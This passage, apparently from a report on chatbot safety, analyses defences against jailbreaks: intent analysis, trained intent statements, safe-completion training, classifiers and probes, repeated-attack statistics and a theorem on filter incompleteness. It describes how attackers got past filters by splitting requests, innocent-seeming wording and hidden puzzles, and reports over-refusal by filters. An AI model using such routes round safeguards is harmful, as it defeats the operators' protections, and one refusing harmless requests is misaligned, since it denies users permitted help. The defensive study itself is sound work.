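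Part of this improvement may come from how safe answers were counted. For most of the collections, an answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusals, which included "illegal" and "unethical". A model could therefore give harmful help and still pass by remarking that the act was illegal. A method that tells the model to think about the law seems likely to produce more such remarks.

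It is also unclear how much the stated purpose contributed. When Zhang, Ding and colleagues replaced the statements with random words, attacks in one collection succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, far less often than with no defence. They attribute this to the format of the exchange, and the reminder about safety in the second instruction probably helped too. Stating a purpose also did not guarantee a safe answer. The model MPT-30B produced a statement for nearly every attack in one collection but still gave harmful answers to 19 per cent of them.

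Running the model a second time raised the average time per request on Vicuna-7B from 10.2 seconds to 17.3. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also tried putting both stages into a single instruction, which was faster. This version did about as well as the two-stage version on Vicuna-13B, but on the weaker ChatGLM-6B it left an attack success rate of 39 per cent on one collection, compared with 6 per cent for the two-stage version.

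The method had a mixed effect on ordinary requests. In a comparison of answers to general questions, Vicuna-13B's win rate against an older model rose from 71.4 to 73.5 per cent, but DeepSeek-67B's fell from 86.4 to 78.6 per cent. These figures measure general answer quality and are a poor measure of false refusals. A later team tested for those directly and found that the two-stage method made models refuse harmless questions much more often.

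### Training a model to state the purpose first

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria thought the two-stage method depended too heavily on how well a model could already recognise a disguised purpose. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), they trained models to recognise such purposes, using a method they call Intent-FT.

1. They took 100 harmful requests, each in a plain version and a disguised one.
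2. A stronger model read both versions and wrote out some reasoning that led from the disguised version to the plain one. It had the plain version in front of it, so it did not need to guess the purpose.
3. The stronger model then wrote a safe reply.
4. The researchers added ordinary requests, usually five for each harmful one, with a statement of purpose and a useful answer for each.
5. They trained the target model to produce the reasoning and then the reply from the request alone, which in the harmful cases was the disguised version.

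When someone uses the trained model, the application adds a marker to the end of each request, which makes the model begin its response by stating the request's purpose. The statements of purpose in the training examples never label a request as safe or harmful. Yeo and colleagues feared that a model trained to write such labels would sometimes label an honest request harmful and then refuse it.

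They tested the method on 100 harmful requests, using several attacks. For comparison, they tested the earlier method of intention analysis on the same models. It ran in two stages on Llama and Qwen, but as a single instruction on GPT-4.1 mini to save money. The table shows the highest success rate among the attacks made through the prompt in each case.

| Model | No defence | Intention analysis | Intent-FT |
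|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

Intention analysis did far worse here than in its original tests. These attacks were more persistent. One could try up to 45 versions of each request and needed only one to work. Intent-FT did better on every model, but the 45-version attack still succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini on two in five requests.

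Yeo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if another model rated the answer's harmfulness 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, so the table leaves out partial successes. On GPT-4.1 mini, the best attack against Intent-FT averaged 6.5. If 40 of 100 answers scored 10, the other 60 must have averaged about 4.2. Some of those answers probably gave the attacker something useful.

Yeo and colleagues tested for false refusals with 250 XSTest questions that look alarming but are harmless, such as one from a student who wants to "smash" an exam. Llama and GPT-4.1 mini refused fewer of these questions with Intent-FT than with no defence. In the exam example, the trained model correctly identified that the student wanted to do well, whereas some other defences led the model to refuse or to treat the question as possible cheating. General ability declined only slightly, with accuracy on three reasoning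 tests falling by at most 4.8 percentage points.

A further experiment suggests that the content of the statements matters, despite the earlier result with random words. Yeo and colleagues reran attacks that had worked on the untrained models, after adding the statements of purpose that the trained models had written. Far fewer attacks then worked on the untrained Llama, and almost none worked on GPT-4.1 mini. The statements helped Qwen much less, perhaps because its safety training was weaker to begin with, so it was less likely to refuse a harmful request even when the purpose was stated.

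### A separate analyser

An operator can also leave the judgement of intent entirely to a second model, which assesses the conversation before the chatbot answers. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built such an analyser to compare with their own defence, which sends attackers harmless decoy answers.

1. The analyser receives the user's latest request together with the earlier conversation, since a harmful purpose may emerge only gradually.
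2. It writes down its reasons and a verdict of "malicious" or "benign". Its instructions warn that a user may fake good intentions, and that honest requests can also contain patterns common in jailbreaks.
3. The software collects several verdicts and counts them as votes. One side must lead by at least two votes.
4. If neither side does, the analyser considers the request again, along with the competing reasons.
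5. A malicious verdict produces a refusal. A benign one lets the request through to the chatbot.

This analyser is a general-purpose model with a prompt, unlike the classifiers that companies train on examples of harmful text. Zhao and colleagues tested it on four sets of harmful tasks, using one attack that fits in a single message and another that takes place over a conversation. These were the attacks' success rates against GPT-4.1 mini.

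| Test set | Single message, no analyser | Single message, with analyser | Conversation, no analyser | Conversation, with analyser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 86% | 57% | 77% | 60% |
| AdvBench | 90% | 48% | 98% | 60% |
| JailbreakBench | 88% | 65% | 94% | 66% |
| AIR-Bench | 85% | 51% | 96% | 78% |

On average, the analyser reduced the success rate of the single-message attack from 87 to 55 per cent, and that of the conversation attack from 91 to 66 per cent. In a larger test, with 3,817 tasks and the open model GPT-OSS, the conversation attack succeeded 88.7 per cent of the time without the analyser and 86.6 per cent with it. Access to the whole conversation evidently did little to help the analyser recognise an attack spread across several messages.

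A newer model might make a better analyser, and operators can combine an analyser with other defences. Zhao and colleagues report no false refusal rate for theirs, so it is hard to tell whether even the larger reductions would be worthwhile.

### What the words leave out

Better models could improve on all three methods. However, some of what the methods need to know is not in the text at all.

Requests that can serve both good and bad purposes are called dual-use, and they are common in biology and computer security. An analyser that has to label them "malicious" or "benign" may end up relying on tone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's model o3, which had learned to answer or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The model answered fully when a question about setting off fireworks material read like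 an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same technical details. An answer to either version would have been equally useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

If an application asks why a user wants to know how to pick a lock, a burglar can say that he has lost his key, and nothing in the text shows whether he has. Training doesn't remove this difficulty. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers that learn to write down the user's goal before they label a request harmful or safe. During training, another model checks whether each statement agrees with a reference description of the same request. This is a sensible way to teach careful reading, but agreement between two descriptions of a request is not evidence of what the user will do with the answer.

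A user can also split a malicious task across several requests that each look harmless. An analyser that reads the whole conversation may detect this, although the results above suggest that the chance may be small. If the user starts a new conversation for each request, the analyser cannot detect it unless the operator keeps records across conversations and can connect them.

The analyser also has to process the attacker's message, and it is usually a language model with the same weaknesses as the one it protects. Yeo and colleagues found that statements of purpose from the two-stage method often missed the hidden harm, and that the model then complied with the attack. If the analyser is separate from the chatbot, an attacker has to get past two models, which is harder, but one message may mislead both.

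The problem is simpler for the furniture shop. An honest refund claim and a dishonest one can have the same stated purpose, getting money back for a broken table, so an analyser that correctly identifies this purpose still doesn't help the shop decide which customer to refuse.

### When almost everyone is honest

Even a much better analyser than any of these would make most of its accusations against honest people. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. An analyser catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags

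0.95 × 100 = 95 malicious requests, and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 honest ones.

Of the 10,094 requests it flags, only 95 are malicious, or about one in 106. More generally, if m is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the analyser catches, and f the share of honest requests that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

c·m / (c·m + f·(1 − m)).

When malicious requests are very rare, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on how often the analyser flags honest requests. Even if it caught all 100 malicious requests instead of 95, only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct while it caught 95, it would have to flag no more than 95 of the 999,900 honest requests, or about one in 10,500.

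Tests of the usual size cannot establish a rate that low. If a model refused none of the 250 questions in XSTest, the result would show with 95 per cent confidence only that its true rate of false refusals on similar questions was below about 1.2 per cent. The questions are deliberately tricky, so the rate on ordinary messages is probably lower, but nobody can work out from the test how much lower. To measure that rate, an operator would have to run the analyser on a large sample of real messages and have people check what it flags.

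Adding a second analyser may not solve the problem, because both would judge the same words. If one wrongly flags a question, such as the student's about smashing an exam, the other may well flag it too. A second analyser would help more if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would then flag about 100 of the 9,999 honest requests again, along with about 90 of the 95 malicious ones, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct.

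A much larger share of flags is correct where malicious requests are common. Suppose 100 out of 2,000 refund claims at the shop are dishonest. An analyser with the same error rates would flag 95 dishonest claims and 19 honest ones, so five flags in six would be correct. An operator can therefore benefit more from an analyser by using it only on requests where abuse is frequent or costly. However, the text of a refund claim gives little evidence of intent, so an analyser would be unlikely to reach those error rates.

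The response to a flag also matters. Refusing 9,999 honest people to stop 95 malicious ones is hard to justify for a chatbot that sells furniture. If a flag only leads the chatbot to ask a question or answer more cautiously, a mistake inconveniences an honest user much less.

### Judging the answer instead

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI propose basing a model's response mainly on the harm in the answer, and secondarily on the user's purpose. OpenAI used this method, called safe completion, to train GPT-5. The company's earlier policy was for a model to refuse any request that seemed to be for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, what a model may say depends on whether it would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not instructions that someone could follow.

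In the first stage of training, the model learns to choose among answering fully, giving limited general guidance, and declining with an explanation and some alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning. One score, s, measures how well the answer keeps to the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another, h, measures how helpful it is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

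r = h · s.

Suppose a full answer to a risky question would score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while safe general advice might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give the advice. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as pointing to a safer alternative, so training rewards the model for doing more than refusing even when it cannot give any of the information requested.

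Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe and 87 per cent of the old version's, so safety was about the same. The reviewers found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the old version more helpful in 30 per cent, with the rest tied.

GPT-5 also did better than o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. It gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often when the user's purpose was unclear and 10 points more often when it was malicious. GPT-5 was a stronger model in other ways, so the new training may account for only part of the improvement. GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per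 cent of o3's.

The user's purpose still matters under the policy. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would give anyone else. That seems right, because people who announce a harmful purpose rarely have legitimate reasons for asking. But in other cases, the model no longer has to be sure of the user's purpose.

Later evidence shows that judging answers is difficult too. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each built around a single task. Each set has a version with a clearly good purpose, one with a clearly bad purpose, an ambiguous one, and four rewordings of the ambiguous one. They ran the prompts on 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and had another model grade the answers.

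Small changes in wording often altered whether the models answered safely. They answered all five ambiguous versions of a task safely in 53 per cent of cases and none safely in 21 per cent. In the remaining 25 per cent, they answered only some versions safely. A user who gets a safe answer can therefore sometimes get an unsafe one by rephrasing.

Answers to the ambiguous prompts that stayed on the topic but kept to generalities were not reliably safe either. The grader judged 58 per cent of them unsafe, slightly more than the 52 per cent for direct answers. Leaving out the steps does not help much if the answer still explains where the weak points are. For the locked cabinet, a general account of how cheap locks fail could still be useful to a burglar. The grader judged only 19 per cent of answers unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that.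 Instructions for ordering a replacement key with proof of purchase, for example, would help the cabinet's owner and be of little use to anyone else.

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues also showed each model the prompt again, without its earlier answer, and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models answered that no caution was needed. GPT-5.4 more often answered that it should limit its response or refuse, although it had not done so the first time. Improving such a model's judgement of requests would help less than getting it to apply that judgement while it writes.

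Some researchers still see a use for refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between requests a model answers and those it refuses, but turns the refusals into explanations with constructive alternatives. This makes a false refusal less frustrating, but the model must still decide which requests to refuse.

Judging the answer works best when the information itself is dangerous, as it is with most jailbreaks. It does little to stop false refund claims at the shop, because a message confirming a refund is harmless as text and is the correct answer if the table really arrived broken.

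### Checking who is asking

If an operator cannot tell a user's purpose from the conversation, it can look for evidence elsewhere. Companies that make models began doing this for computer security in 2026. A request to find or repair a flaw in a program can come from a defender or an attacker, as in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, and refusing it leaves a defender without help.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme is based on the premise that defenders should have broad access to advanced capabilities, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026). The programme opened in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to provide more evidence that they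 work in cyber defence. Companies can apply on behalf of their teams.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of customer checks that banks perform. People who do not meet the requirements can still use ChatGPT with standard access. A false alarm does less harm when honest users have a way to get a fuller answer, so a model can be cautious with unverified users.

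A verified account is also worth stealing, so members must protect theirs with a physical security key, which makes it much harder for a thief with a stolen password to use the account's permissions. Biometric Update gave the deadline for existing members as 1 September 2026, while OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* gives it as 1 October.

Identity checks still do not reveal what a person intends. OpenAI requires that requests concern systems the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test, but a verified user could lie about that in the chat as easily as anyone else. Verified users would take a bigger risk by lying, because the company knows who they are and can withdraw their access. The checks also exclude some honest people, because individual members need a paid plan, a security key and suitable documents, which may be too much for a student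 or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software.

The furniture shop can do something similar on a smaller scale by having customers log in. This links each chat to the customer's orders and lets the shop see how many tables he has reported broken this year. A customer with six such claims deserves a closer look, regardless of what he writes. But his first dishonest claim will look just like an honest one, and somebody would have to inspect the table to tell them apart.

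## Filters on requests and answers, and repeated attempts

An operator that can't tell which users are lying can still block requests and answers that look dangerous. A filter is a classifier that runs alongside the main model and only labels text as allowed or blocked. The operator can replace or retrain the filter without changing the main model.

### What a filter receives

An input filter receives the user's message, often with the earlier conversation, before the main model answers. If the filter blocks the message, the main model never runs on it. But the filter can't base its decision on the answer, so it may block messages that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly.

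An output filter checks the model's answer, but many applications display the answer while the model is still writing it, so the filter has to check incomplete text and be able to stop the answer partway. A filter that receives only the answer can also miss harm that depends on the question. For example, "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless after a question about wood glue, but perhaps not after one about poison.

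*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier system at Anthropic that had one filter for requests and another for answers. Some split up a request so that no part of it looked harmful to the input filter. Others got the model to word its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which receives both sides of the conversation. It assesses the request first, then keeps reassessing the exchange as the answer grows.

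### Lists of phrases and topics

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden phrases. David C warns operators about this approach because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways. A list also blocks innocent messages. A customer who complains that the delivery driver disregarded her instructions may use some of the same words as an attacker.

A topic classifier judges the subject of a message instead of its wording, so paraphrasing is less likely to defeat it. The car dealer in California could have used one to reject Chris White's request for a computer program. It would probably not have prevented the one-dollar Tahoe deal, because that conversation was about buying a car.

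Messages about more than one subject are also hard to filter. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot to file a return for her lamp and, in the same message, to write her son's history essay. If the classifier judges each message as a whole, the shop must refuse both requests or allow both. The shop could classify each sentence separately, but the topic of a sentence often depends on the sentences before it, as in "Now do the same for the other one."

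A filter that blocks a whole topic to prevent serious harm also blocks harmless questions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon and the company had not yet built a more precise filter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the filter, although the same question later got a normal answer.

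A topic classifier can also serve as a first check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system at OpenAI in which a fast classifier determines whether content relates to biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the content that does. A message on two subjects is less of a problem here, because mentioning biology leads to a closer look rather than directly to a refusal.

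### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

A trained classifier can learn distinctions within a topic. Anthropic trains its filters from a constitution, a set of written rules about what is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced this method. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

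1. Researchers write rules describing harmful and permissible content.
2. A language model uses the rules to generate a large number of examples of both kinds.
3. The researchers add altered versions of these examples, so that the classifier learns to recognise disguised requests. They also add a large pool of harmless text, to reduce false refusals.
4. They train a model to give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores.
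5. They choose a threshold, and the application blocks anything that scores above it.

Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that only 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, scored above them. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but block more honest users.

A threshold chosen in this way gives a predictable refusal rate only on conversations similar to those used to set it. Three systems with thresholds set on WildChat refused between 0.036 and 0.073 per cent of requests in Anthropic's traffic. A chemistry teacher would probably be refused much more often than the average user.

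Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to also block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". It makes the filters less likely to miss a harmful request, and a user who gets only slightly past them is unlikely to reach dangerous material.

After Amazon researchers reported a way around these filters, the US government issued an order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

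Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of mistake at the expense of the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that interventions in biology fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no figure for how often it missed such research, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient boundary.

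Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 per cent fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters after an update in September.

When one of these filters blocks a request to Fable 5, the application sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing. Anthropic can use a stricter filter because honest users whose requests are blocked still get an answer.

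### What the constitutional classifiers achieved

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, from 2025, reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes as not statistically significant.

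The version that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 is much cheaper, largely because it reuses the main model's own calculations. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns these into a score. For activations ψ at a given token, the score is

z = W · ψ + b,

where training determines the weights W and the constant b. The full system has three steps.

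1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. The software averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a separate exchange classifier examines the conversation. This happened with about 5.5 per cent of traffic.
3. The software combines the two scores as 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier), and refuses if the result is too high.

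A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 combine to −0.25, so the classifier can cancel a false alarm from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

The probe and the separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes. Combining them improved the results more than combining two separate classifiers, whose outputs agreed more closely.

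To test the system, Anthropic paid people to look for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of points. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unprotected model's answer. A strategy that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

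The table compares four systems tested this way. The first is a version of the 2025 design, and the amount of computation it uses is the baseline.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests refused in real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
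| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in cost is very large. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000, is also impressive. It is a twentieth of the false alarm rate assumed earlier for an intent analyser.

The evidence that the latest system is also the hardest to defeat is weaker. The 198,000 attempts against it produced one high-risk vulnerability. At the rate for two exchange classifiers, the same number of attempts would have produced one or two on average, so this is not much of an improvement. At the rate for separate input and output filters, the average would have been about four, but one or none would still occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

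During the tests, nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two systems. But experts working outside the bounty programme later found such strategies against the two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic tested the latest system for an estimated 1,736 hours, which is long for a test, but a determined group could spend more time than that.

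All these results concern weapons, where the company can describe the forbidden content fairly precisely. An operator with different rules would need different training examples and a new test.

### What a probe detects

A probe may respond to something other than what its designers intended. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods that use a model's internal state to detect prompt injection. For each of two open models, they adapted all five methods to the same 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts. They measured how likely each method was to score a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. This probability is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

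One method, PIShield, learns to recognise whether an injection is present. On the Qwen model, it was better at detecting attacks that failed anyway, scoring 0.90 for these and only 0.64 for attacks that succeeded. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from its original task, scored 0.95 for successful attacks and 0.69 for failed ones. The same pattern appeared on the other model.

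These were indirect attacks, and Gupta and Tembey warn that the results can depend strongly on how the prompt is laid out. Attention Tracker's method may also be less suited to a chatbot that takes its task from the customer, since a malicious request is then the task itself. For any filter, the overall detection rate can be misleading. An operator needs to know how many attacks still succeed with the filter in place, because a filter that catches 90 per cent of attacks may achieve little if the 10 per cent it misses are the ones that work.

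### An attacker who sees the reply

A malicious user sees the reply within seconds, whereas someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never find out whether a model read it. If the application refuses a request, the user can change it and try again, learning a little more each time about what the application will refuse.

Hiding the filter's decisions would make it harder to probe. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with Fable 5's safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said invisible ones could be narrower and produce very few false positives, so it could release the model sooner. Anthropic then decided that this had been "the wrong tradeoff" and began telling users when the safeguards applied. Honest users need to know why an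 answer is worse than usual, but telling them also helps attackers probe the filter.

The simplest calculation of what repeated attempts can achieve assumes that they are independent, with the same chance of success p each time. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The table compares those results with this formula, using the published figure for one attempt as p.

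| Attempts | Published success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because some of the test's scenarios were much harder to attack than others. For example, suppose each attempt had a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The overall success rate would be 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 34 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred, which almost exactly matches the published rates.

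Many other mixtures would also fit the three figures, so this doesn't establish what happened. But if it is roughly right, the average of 63 per cent would describe neither group. A patient attacker would almost always succeed in the vulnerable scenarios and never in the others. An operator would not know in advance which group its application belonged to.

These figures are for a 2025 model, and Narisetty and colleagues describe the attacks as indirect. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, success rates rose "across the board" when the benchmark also included direct attacks and jailbreaks. The figures may therefore understate the risk from a malicious user of that model. The benchmark drew on a collection of attacks that had already worked on several models. A person who adjusts each attempt based on the last reply may do better than one who works through a collection.

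Newer models resist direct attacks better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of the direct attacks that OpenAI's attacking model produced in 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 5 per cent after 100 attempts and 39 per cent after 1,000. The true figures could be lower if some requests never succeed, or higher if the attacker learns from each reply.

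Companies differ in how much they publish about repeated attempts. VentureBeat found that, for models released in spring 2026, Anthropic published prompt injection results for up to 200 attempts, OpenAI published a single score, and Google and Meta published no results for repeated attempts. Even if a single score is accurate, readers can learn little from it about how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

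### Safeguards over 200 attempts

A safeguard may help less against repeated attempts than against a single one. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 describes a test in which a program repeatedly revised indirect attacks on models that were operating a computer. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its standard mode, the first attempt succeeded in 28.4 per cent of cases without extra safeguards and 18.9 per cent with them. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 85.7 per cent without the safeguards and 92.9 per cent with them.

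The safeguards probably did not make the model easier to attack. Both of the 200-attempt figures are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. If so, the figures differ by a single scenario. But by 200 attempts, the safeguards' advantage on the first attempt had disappeared.

On Opus 4.5 in its standard mode, the same safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 28.6 to 14.3 per cent. With extended reasoning, no attack succeeded, even without the safeguards. The next version, Opus 4.6, was more vulnerable in a similar test with extended reasoning. VentureBeat reports that 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

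Safeguards can therefore still make a difference after many attempts, but an operator cannot tell how much from a test that allows only one attempt. A test with a fixed set of attacks is not enough either. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adaptive attackers, who know the defence and adjust to it, defeated most of twelve published defences in tests in 2025.

### Raising the cost of an attack

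A filter that someone can eventually defeat may still prevent most of the harm. Many people who type a forbidden request out of curiosity or anger will give up after a refusal or two, and those who continue may need a lot of time. In Anthropic's tests, finding a strategy that worked on all eight weapons questions took an average of 27 hours against the separate input and output filters. The only such strategy found against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

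Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with and without two attacks. The model answered 74.2 per cent correctly without an attack, but 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. An attacker who needs reliable technical help may therefore get past the filter and receive a wrong answer. The difference between the two attacks is worrying, though, because somebody may find one that reduces accuracy less.

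Successful jailbreaks also vary in seriousness. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which produce one kind of forbidden answer, from universal ones, which work across a whole class of requests. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that also considers whether a jailbreak gives people abilities they could not get from existing tools. A jailbreak would score low on that measure if it got a model to repeat something in a library book, and high if it produced detailed help that even an expert would lack.

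### Monitoring and account bans

An attacker will probably need to refine an attack over several attempts before it works, so an operator that notices the failures may be able to respond before the first success. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model receives and produces and its use of tools. At the furniture shop, a customer whose chat repeatedly triggers look-ups of other people's orders deserves attention even if every look-up fails.

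The operator can suspend an account that repeatedly sets off alarms. Suppose each attempt has a 4.7 per cent chance of success, every failure raises an alarm, and the operator closes an account after three alarms. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is 1 − 0.953³, or 13.4 per cent. With unlimited attempts, the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually.

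Bans work only if new accounts are hard to get. With ten accounts, the same attacker would have 30 attempts and a 76 per cent chance of success. The furniture shop has an advantage because customers need an account with a genuine order before they can ask for a refund. The operator of a free chatbot that requires only an email address has much less control over how often someone returns.

Bans can also punish honest users, because a filter's false alarms tend to fall on the same people. If the false alarms were independent and the filter wrongly flagged one message in 2,000, a user who sent 100 messages would have only about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three or more. But a nurse who asks about poisons every day may soon have three, so someone should read her messages before closing her account.

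Anthropic combines filters with monitoring of this kind. It analyses patterns of misuse after the event, and in 2025 it reported that it monitored its coding product extensively for malicious activity and intervened on accounts where necessary. Monitoring can find a user who spreads a harmful project across several conversations, even if every message got past the filters. It can't undo an answer the user has already received, so it is less useful when one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

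### Whether a filter can be complete

Better training might continue to reduce the number of attacks that get through. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient input filter can stop every attack without also blocking innocent requests.

Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, and asks for the remainder when n divides

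r^(2^t).

Without the primes, the only known way to find the answer is to square r, take the remainder after dividing by n, and do the same with each new remainder, for t squarings in all. If n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Squaring 2 five times gives 2³², and someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can reduce that exponent. The remainders repeat whenever the exponent increases by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so 2³² leaves the same remainder as 2¹², which is 4. With very large primes and a large t, this shortcut remains fast, but repeated squaring can take as much computing time as the puzzle's maker wishes.

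Ball and colleagues consider a harmful request locked inside such a puzzle and hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt. They construct a model that has enough time to solve the puzzle and then follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have enough time to solve it. Until someone solves the puzzle, no efficient test can distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem depends on several assumptions.

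- Time-lock puzzles must exist. Cryptographers widely believe that they do, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter must be much faster than the model, and must work without access to the model's internal calculations.
- There must be many different innocent prompts, so that a harmful one can be hidden among them.
- The filter must accept innocent prompts with high probability.

Ball and colleagues also prove only that such a model exists. They acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, and the proof doesn't show that a commercial chatbot would solve a hidden puzzle and obey what it found. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter is complete, but it isn't evidence of how often a particular filter fails.

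They extend the result to slower, more powerful filters by assuming that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key with him. This extension is more relevant to someone using a model from an untrusted supplier than to the furniture shop, whose model has no secret arrangement with its customers.

Output filters can read the answer, but Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for them, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem concerns answers whose harm is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan that would quietly exclude certain groups of customers. Ball and colleagues point out that when harmful answers are easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem therefore does not rule out a filter that reliably recognises instructions for a known weapon.

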